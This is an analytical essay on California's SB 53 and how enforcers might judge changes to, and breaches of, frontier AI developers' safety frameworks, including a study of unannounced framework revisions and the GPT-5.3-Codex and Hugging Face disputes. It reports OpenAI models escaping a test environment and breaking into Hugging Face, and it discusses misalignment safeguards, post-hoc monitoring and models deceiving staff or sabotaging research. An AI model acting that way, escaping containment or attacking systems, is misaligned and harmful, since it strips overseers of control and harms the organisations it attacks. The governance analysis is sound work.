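A frontier developer could write a change plan into its framework under the heading SB 53 already provides. The plan might list safety fine-tuning, speed improvements and further reinforcement learning up to a stated amount as routine changes, and name the tests the developer will run after each. It might also commit the developer to publishing a new transparency report if a test result passes a stated limit or if it removes a safeguard. The developer would know in advance which changes it could make without a new report, and an enforcer would have specific commitments to check.

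The comparison is limited because the FDA can reject a plan that allows too much, whereas no California agency approves frameworks, so a developer could pre-authorise nearly anything. Stroke software also performs a single task, and there is an agreed way to measure how well it does so. The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a training run has changed only by testing the model afterwards, and the dangerous changes may be unplanned. A plan for a frontier model would therefore have to rely more on limits on the results of changes than on a list of permitted changes.

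### A bright line or a flexible standard

People who favour a numerical rule can argue that everyone knows in advance when it applies. A developer files a report if it adds more than a given share of compute or moves up a tier. The Attorney General can prove a breach from company records without experts disputing what "substantially" means, and competitors face the same test. That matters when a violation can cost up to $1 million, because courts are reluctant to punish a company for misjudging a vague word.

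Developers can plan around a fixed compute threshold. If the limit is one third, a developer could stop at 30%. The threshold can also become outdated, because a share of compute that marked a major change in 2025 may be routine by 2027, or may be more than a major change requires if training becomes more efficient.

A standard such as "substantially modified" or "materially undermined" can cover a stronger harness or a withdrawn classifier without new legislation. Anthropic argues for flexible requirements that can change as best practice develops, and the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) warns that acting too early risks entrenching policies that do not work. But at present the developer applies the standard, and the developer also pays for the testing and may be embarrassed by the results. California enacted a flexible standard without assigning an agency to define what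 it means in practice.

Legislators could combine the two approaches by naming a few changes that always require a report, such as a higher capability tier, a large addition of compute or the removal of a safeguard that the last assessment relied on, and keeping the general phrase for everything else. The list would settle the easy cases with little effort. Developers would probably object to the cost of extra reports, but SB 53 lets them use a system card, and a short supplement to the last report might be enough for a modest update.

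California's process for revising definitions may not address when a changed model counts as a new one. The Department of Technology's yearly advice, due from January 2027, covers the three terms that decide which models and companies fall under the law. "Substantially modified", which the act leaves undefined, is not one of them. The department could still comment on that term, though the act does not assign it that task. Under the act, the department is to aim for definitions that companies can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, which favours bright-line rules.

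Even a good recommendation would take time to become law, because the legislature has to act on it. As GovBuddy notes, most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so a definition recommended in January 2027 would probably not bind anyone before January 2028. SB 1047 would have let a new state division update the bill's central definition from 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power.

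New York may be the first to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Its law uses the same trigger as California's, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules once the act takes effect in January 2027. A New York definition would not bind a California court, but a company that sells the same model in both states would have little reason to apply two different tests.

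## When a change to a framework must be disclosed

A developer can change its commitments to the public without changing any of its models. Suppose its framework requires stronger security for any model that passes a certain cyber test, and the company then makes the test harder to pass. The framework would then no longer require the promised security for some models. Under SB 53, a changed model may require a new transparency report, whereas a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

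### Thirty days in California, five in Europe

One sentence of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires a developer to publish a changed framework and a justification "for that modification". The developer does not have to announce the change in advance, get anyone's approval, notify a state agency or keep the previous version online. Because "modification" is singular, one explanation for a whole revision is probably enough, even if the revision alters dozens of promises. The section sets no standard for a good justification, but a materially misleading one could break the separate rule against misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

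California does not define "material modification" or require developers to supply their own test for it, although it does require one for changed models. A developer need only describe how it revisits and updates its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. Deleting a promise to stop training is obviously material, unlike correcting a spelling mistake. In less clear cases, a modification could reasonably be read as material if it alters what the developer has committed to do on any of the ten matters a framework must cover. A developer could answer that "material" refers to the framework as a whole, and that changing one promise among fifty is therefore not material.

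The EU Code of Practice sets a shorter deadline than California's law and requires slightly more. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, signatories must assess the framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. If a company changed its framework on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to get the update to the AI Office by 8 March and disclose it to Californians by 31 March. METR's (2025) template framework, which draws on both sets of rules, includes a changelog section, so one document could meet both sets of requirements.

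Neither set of rules clearly requires a developer to list the promises it has changed. A changelog could explain "how" the framework changed with a line for each promise or for each chapter.

### How much of a revision developers announce

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much developers' own accounts of their revisions leave out. The study covers the twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu collected 43 framework files and every changelog, marked-up comparison or announcement that came with them. Seven developers had issued at least two versions, giving nineteen consecutive pairs. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries. A commitment is any statement that binds a developer to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".

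A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment, such as the models or risks it covers;
- the threshold or trigger that brings it into play;
- the actor, meaning who has to do something, outside parties included;
- the strength of the obligation, for instance "will" becoming "may";
- what the developer discloses, and to whom;
- the consequence that follows from a given result.

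Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. If M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then

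strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M.

Eight of the twelve framework revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced and is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate counts only the changes that were not announced at all and is 30% (118 of 392).

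| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
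| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

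The other four revisions were xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them. The latest, of 30 June 2026, made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. In one, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test called MASK with a general criterion of acceptable risk. The document has had "Frontier Artificial Intelligence" in its title since 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. If the document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the June revision was very likely a material modification, and xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. xAI may have published one somewhere that Zhu did not look. If it did not, the Attorney General could prove the violation largely from public documents.

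### One change through the coding

The first version of Microsoft's framework promised an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months. The version of February 2026 promises one at least every twelve months. The coding of this change has four steps:

1. Both sentences govern the same practice, so the second is the successor of the first.
2. The interval has doubled, which alters when the duty falls due. The change is therefore material, whereas a rewording with the same force would not be.
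3. Microsoft now has to hold fewer discussions, so the commitment is weaker.
4. Microsoft's changelog has the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the interval changed but not that it became longer, so the change is partially announced.

The change counts as silent in the strict rate but not in the lenient one. Microsoft's strict rate is (13 + 5) ÷ 21, or 86%, and its lenient rate is 13 ÷ 21, or 62%. An earlier round of coding treated the changelog line as a full announcement, which would have made the strict rate 17 ÷ 21, or 81%. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a yearly review, so Microsoft reduced a stricter promise to the legal minimum when it aligned with its obligations.

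Lengthening the interval between discussions would probably not be a material modification of a whole framework under SB 53. Zhu applies "material" to individual commitments, so the 252 silent or partially announced changes are not 252 violations of California law.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic's AI model Claude did the first round of coding, including for Anthropic's own documents. Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and decided the disputed cases. Nobody else coded the changes independently, although other runs and versions of Claude repeated parts of the work.

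The strict rate changed less than the lenient one under these checks. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether developers had announced a change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, though their strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were close to Zhu's 58%. Counting by document section instead of by commitment gives a strict rate of 49%. It seems safe to conclude that developers fail to clearly identify about half to two thirds of material changes.

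The finding that developers are less open about weakening a commitment is less certain. On the lenient standard the difference almost disappears, with 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones disclosed. Developers apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often, but are less likely to say explicitly that a commitment has become weaker. Zhu's significance test for the gap on the strict standard treats every change as independent, and Zhu distrusts that test elsewhere in the study because changes in the same revision tend to be alike. The gap runs the same way in seven of eight revisions, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if weakening and strengthening were equally likely to be disclosed.

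Zhu's coding rules also raise the share of weakenings, because a change that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another counts as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones, so silence did not fall after the duty to justify changes began. This is a weak test of the law, partly because one of the later revisions changed a document that its developer regards as outside SB 53.

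### Anthropic's two documents

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also pledged to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that required the company's third level of security, and not to resume until that security was in place.

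Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Neither commitment applies if a less careful rival is close behind.

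In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

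Anthropic was open about loosening its unilateral commitments, and Zhu codes the end of the pause pledge as announced. But under the strict standard, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes count as silent. For example, Anthropic did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved commitments on security audits into another document without telling readers where to find them.

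Anthropic has handled smaller revisions better. Its version history includes a redline, a copy of the text with every insertion and deletion marked, for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 3.0. The entry for version 3.4 (July 2026) describes five changes. Under one of them, Anthropic must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, which readers can easily see is a weaker requirement.

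In Anthropic's view, none of these revisions triggered a duty under SB 53. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and complies with the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. If Anthropic is right, California's rule on framework changes did not apply when it withdrew its pause pledge. An enforcer could object that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and that the voluntary policy fits the definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

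Anthropic revised the Frontier Compliance Framework three times between March and July 2026. In March, according to the changelog, it revised its risk tiers in all four categories of risk to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This reason may satisfy SB 53, but it does not show whether the tiers became stricter or looser. To find out, a reader would have to compare the old and new texts, but the three earlier versions were no longer available on the portal that hosts the framework when Zhu collected the documents.

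SB 53 does not require a developer to keep superseded versions of its framework public, so Anthropic's withdrawal of them was probably lawful, and it is not evidence that Anthropic loosened anything. But the withdrawal is in tension with Anthropic's own argument for the law. When Anthropic introduced the framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The framework also commits Anthropic to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, and this commitment is binding even though SB 53 never mentions changelogs.

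### Rewriting a promise instead of keeping it

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but also lets the developer change it, so a company about to miss a commitment can try to delete that commitment first. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a legitimate adaptation or a retreat.

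Suppose a framework bars the company from releasing any model above a certain cyber threshold until an outside firm has tested the safeguards. On 1 March, a model crosses the threshold before any outside firm has tested its safeguards. The company deletes the requirement on 2 March and releases the model on 3 March. On 1 April, it publishes the new framework, with the justification that its internal tests are now good enough. The company has met the 30-day deadline, even though its published framework still included the requirement for four weeks after the company had dropped it.

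The Attorney General could reasonably reply that SB 53 puts the duties to comply with a framework and to publish it in the same sentence, which suggests that the published version is binding. On that reading, the old promise held until 1 April and the release broke it. The company would answer that the legislature allowed 30 days for publication and must have expected changes to take effect before they were published. The text supports either reading. The transparency report would limit what the company could conceal, because by 3 March the company would have to summarise how far third parties had taken part in its assessments.

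The case for letting developers revise their promises is also strong. A test that was informative in 2023 may reveal nothing about a model in 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Under the rule Zhu applied to Microsoft, this change counts as a weakening, even though it may have improved the testing. If legislators banned developers from weakening their promises, developers would have a reason to promise less from the start.

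*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a similar argument about the dropped pledge to pause. On balance, GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. It also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

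These arguments justify revising a framework, but not without disclosing the change. An enforcer who suspects evasion should probably look first at the timing. Loosening a threshold a year before any model comes near it plausibly reflects a change of view, while loosening it in the week a model crosses it needs more explanation. Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher capability levels. Checking such a claim requires dated versions of the framework and dated test results.

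### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement.

The evidence for the proposal is suggestive. Developers whose accounts contained more separate items tended to leave less unannounced, while the length of an account in words mattered little, though eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern. Zhu also traced one revision that came with a redline, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. It contained five material changes, and the redline showed all of them. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of the five silent on the strict standard. The cost should be low, because a developer already has both texts, and Anthropic has published redlines for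 five of its eight revisions. (Zhu counts seven revisions, but the nine versions that Anthropic lists make eight.)

A redline shows which words changed but not what the change means. For two of the five changes in version 3.1, neither the redline nor Anthropic's summaries showed whether the change strengthened or weakened the policy. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would be mostly crossed-out text beside new text. A list saying whether each change strengthened or weakened the policy would be more useful there, but the developer would decide what to include. Anthropic said its two main edits in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, whereas Zhu found that the revision as a whole weakened four commitments and added one. A developer could leave a good deal off a list and still honestly believe it was complete.

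A complete list of changes would let customers, employees and legislators see that a developer had weakened its framework. It would not stop the developer from doing so, but informing people is about as much as a disclosure law can achieve. An enforcer could also check how the developer labelled each change, since labelling a weaker promise as stronger might be a misleading statement.

A duty to keep every dated version online would be even cheaper, and legislators should probably adopt it first. Anyone with two versions can mark the differences in minutes. The duty would also expose changes that developers make without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework by deleting a few words. The framework had covered models that match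 or exceed the current frontier, and after the change it covered only those that exceed it.

In California, either duty would need an amendment to SB 53. New York's new office could consider similar requirements under its rule-making power. The AI Office already receives each update from signatories, so it can compare versions itself. It could also ask for changelogs that explain, promise by promise, "how" a framework changed. California officials can save a copy of each public framework and regularly check the published version for edits without any new power. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs changes to AI companies' policies, including some the companies never announced.

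## When a developer has broken its own framework

A saved copy of a framework shows what a developer promised on a given day. To win a penalty, the Attorney General must also show that the developer broke the promise. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 penalises a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but does not define failure to comply. Stelling and colleagues call the point legally unclear, and no court appears to have settled it.

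### What an enforcer must prove

Most of the promises worth enforcing are conditional: if C happens, the developer will do X. An enforcer would have to prove three things:

1. The framework promised X under condition C.
2. C held.
3. The developer did not do X.

The penalty section does not mention intent, so a developer that misread its own framework in good faith has probably still broken it, though the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. If an enforcer is 80% sure of each of the three points, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 51% sure of the whole case (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

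A breach is sometimes easy to prove. In August 2025 xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the honesty test mentioned above. A week later, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Anyone could compare that score with the limit. xAI's only defence was that the promise did not cover a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so no penalty was possible.

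Few promises are this precise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two honest experts could disagree about whether they do. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, uses test results and "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. If the promise is only that OpenAI will take the precautions it judges sufficient, an enforcer has to challenge that judgment.

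OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The level of risk is a matter of opinion, but an enforcer could easily check whether OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

Promises about procedure are generally easier to enforce than promises about safety. OpenAI says that every covered model will go through a set of automated tests before deployment and that the Safety Advisory Group will receive a report on the results. If no report exists, OpenAI has broken the promise, regardless of what the model can do.

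Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether an update met the condition for new evaluations. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

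The jump in score looks like a material increase in performance, whichever underlying model produced it. But if Google ran further evaluations, it may have kept its promise, and only Google has the records to show whether it ran them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within a week The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

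The promise is in a table in the Preparedness Framework that lists safeguards for each capability level. The framework has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. For a High model, the table lists the requirement "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies it to "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

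The condition therefore applies when a model has High cyber capability and is used on a large scale inside the company. It does not depend on release to customers, although the public argument was about the release. Any breach would have begun once OpenAI's own staff were using the model on a large scale. SB 53 would cover only the part of the breach after 1 January 2026.

OpenAI replied that the framework had not promised these safeguards for this model. A note in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI says it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

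The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the table, but in the neighbouring column, which explains why a High model is dangerous. OpenAI also labels the safeguards column "guidelines" and says it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways harm could occur. It could therefore argue that a model not autonomous enough to cause a harm needs no safeguard against it.

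Other parts of the framework support the opposite reading. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, and the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. There would be little reason to list that claim if a model without autonomy needed no such safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it had to make that case in its safeguards assessment.

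Several outside readers rejected OpenAI's explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is useful evidence of how an ordinary reader understood the text, but it does not settle whether autonomy was also necessary to trigger those safeguards.

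The Midas Project probably has the better reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The same reasoning applies to a framework, though it is not a contract, because OpenAI chose the words and could have corrected them before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, made a similar point when he told Nolan that SB 53 lets a company change its plan as needed, but not violate it. A court might still hesitate to penalise a company over unclear wording.

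**Whether the condition held.** OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but was treating the model as High because it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). A developer in OpenAI's position could argue that the promise was never triggered because it had classified the model as High only as a precaution. That argument would be harder to make here because the system card says OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". The table doesn't define "large-scale", but the card describes a monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex in standard setups, which suggests wide use.

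If OpenAI's reading of the promise is right, an enforcer must also prove that the model is capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by Irregular, an AI security company.

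The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. In a lawsuit, however, the state would normally have to prove that the model had it. When nobody can measure autonomy reliably, the uncertainty favours the developer.

**Whether OpenAI acted.** OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it explains why its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could point to other measures, such as training the model to behave as intended, but it publicly argued that the framework did not require the safeguards, rather than that it had them in place.

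The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time, the state had a reasonably strong case. Most of the evidence would come from OpenAI's own publications.

### Whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

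The dispute over the Critical threshold began in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguard and security standards adequate for that level.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

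For *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*, Nolan (2026) asked several people whether the July models met this definition. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model did, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Johnston thought the models met it on "a plain reading", because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

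Johnston also identified the best counter-argument. It is unclear whether the exploits covered "all severity levels", since the models may not have shown they could exploit the most severe flaws, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. It is also doubtful whether two companies' systems count as "many" critical systems.

An enforcer could avoid both problems by relying on the alternative definition. OpenAI (2026) described the models as finding "novel attack paths in real-world systems", and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still dispute whether the targets were hardened or whether the overall strategy was novel. It could also argue that its prompts, which called for advanced exploitation, gave the models more than a high-level goal. Even so, the alternative definition is the stronger basis for a claim.

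OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but said that the incident was unprecedented and that it was reviewing it. On 28 July it added that it would take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. It also said that the more capable of the models was a research prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report of 26 August named this prototype as the main driver of the intrusion. The dispute is therefore largely about a model that outsiders cannot test without OpenAI's help.

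OpenAI did apply the threshold to a different model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company determined on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra models might have Critical cyber capability. The post treats this as separate from the breach and does not classify the prototype. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level, which seems to imply that it had not classified the prototype as Critical.

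Even if the prototype was Critical, an enforcer would have to show that OpenAI failed to halt "further development". The framework leaves unclear whether that means work on the same model, on its successors or on every model with similar abilities. By deactivating the prototype, OpenAI arguably halted the only development that the promise covered. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, which could take less time than putting them into practice. However, other passages require safeguards for Critical models during development.

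The same difficulty arises with Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out High capability. If a model that may be Critical triggers the promise in the same way, OpenAI would have to show that it had already specified the necessary standards when the work continued. OpenAI could answer that a model that "may" be Critical has not reached the threshold.

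OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after the Astra finding, OpenAI still said it would make the update. The word "expect" probably makes the 2025 statement a forecast rather than a promise.

After the July breach, an enforcer may have a better case on the earlier dispute than on the Critical threshold. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, as High in cyber capability. If the models operated independently for days, as Nolan reports, that is evidence of the long-range autonomy OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Even on OpenAI's narrower reading, the misalignment safeguards would then apply to large-scale internal use. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. An enforcer would have to show that Sol itself had this autonomy and that OpenAI was using it internally on a large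 scale without the safeguards. A test in a research environment might not count as deployment.

It is also unclear which document is binding. In February, The Midas Project treated the promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53, but Nolan's July article describes that framework as voluntary. Since May, OpenAI has designated a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. An enforcer would have to find the same promise in that document or argue that the Preparedness Framework also meets the statutory definition.

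### False or misleading statements

The Attorney General can also act under SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about a company's risks and its compliance. The ban isn't limited to the framework itself, so it could cover statements in a system card, a blog post or an executive's interview.

Suppose a framework says that a company "may" hire outside testers. If the company hires none, it hasn't broken the framework, but if it then announces that outsiders tested its latest model, the announcement is false. Whether it is materially false would depend on how much the testing mattered to readers' understanding of the risk.

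To be exempt, a statement must be both reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A company is therefore not protected if it had no reasonable basis for a sincere belief, or if the people who made a plausible statement knew better. A court would probably expect the company to prove the exemption, since defendants usually have to prove the exceptions they rely on, but this isn't stated in the act. The exemption applies only to statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

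Gallagher contrasts the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, where OpenAI says it is activating the associated safeguards, with OpenAI's later admission that its monitoring had limits. Someone who read only the introduction could easily conclude that all the safeguards for High models were in place. But OpenAI disclosed those limits and its reading of the framework in the same document, so bad faith is hard to argue, and the false-statement claim is probably weaker than the claim that OpenAI broke its framework.

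California has since challenged OpenAI's safety statements under other laws. Its November 2026 lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

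### How much twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much developers commit to in their frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they give a score, the passages that support it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

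Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, which the study calls the "peer ceiling."

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

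Several of the weakest areas directly affect whether a breach can be proved. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, so there was no defined commitment to compare with what they did.

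The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a younger field. Their scoring involves judgment and measures written commitments rather than conduct, so a company could do more than it promises. The study also predates the 2026 revisions, including Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause. The ceiling is more useful to legislators than the scores, because at least one company has already written each of the stronger commitments it is based on.

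### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

If the state penalises a company for breaking its word, the company can protect itself by promising less. One company might write that it will not release a model that scores above 50% on a named test, while another writes that it will take appropriate steps if risks become unacceptable. If each then releases a model that scores 60%, only the first has clearly broken its framework, even if it was the more careful of the two.

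There is some evidence that companies behave this way. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty made its release of Grok Code Fast 1 easy to criticise, and Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general criterion of acceptable risk. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did something similar by creating a separate document for SB 53. In Gallagher's account, this legal framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. The timing fits the argument, but neither case proves the motive. Anthropic may have wanted to keep experimenting with its voluntary policy without creating a legal obligation each time, although that would also show that the law discourages detailed promises.

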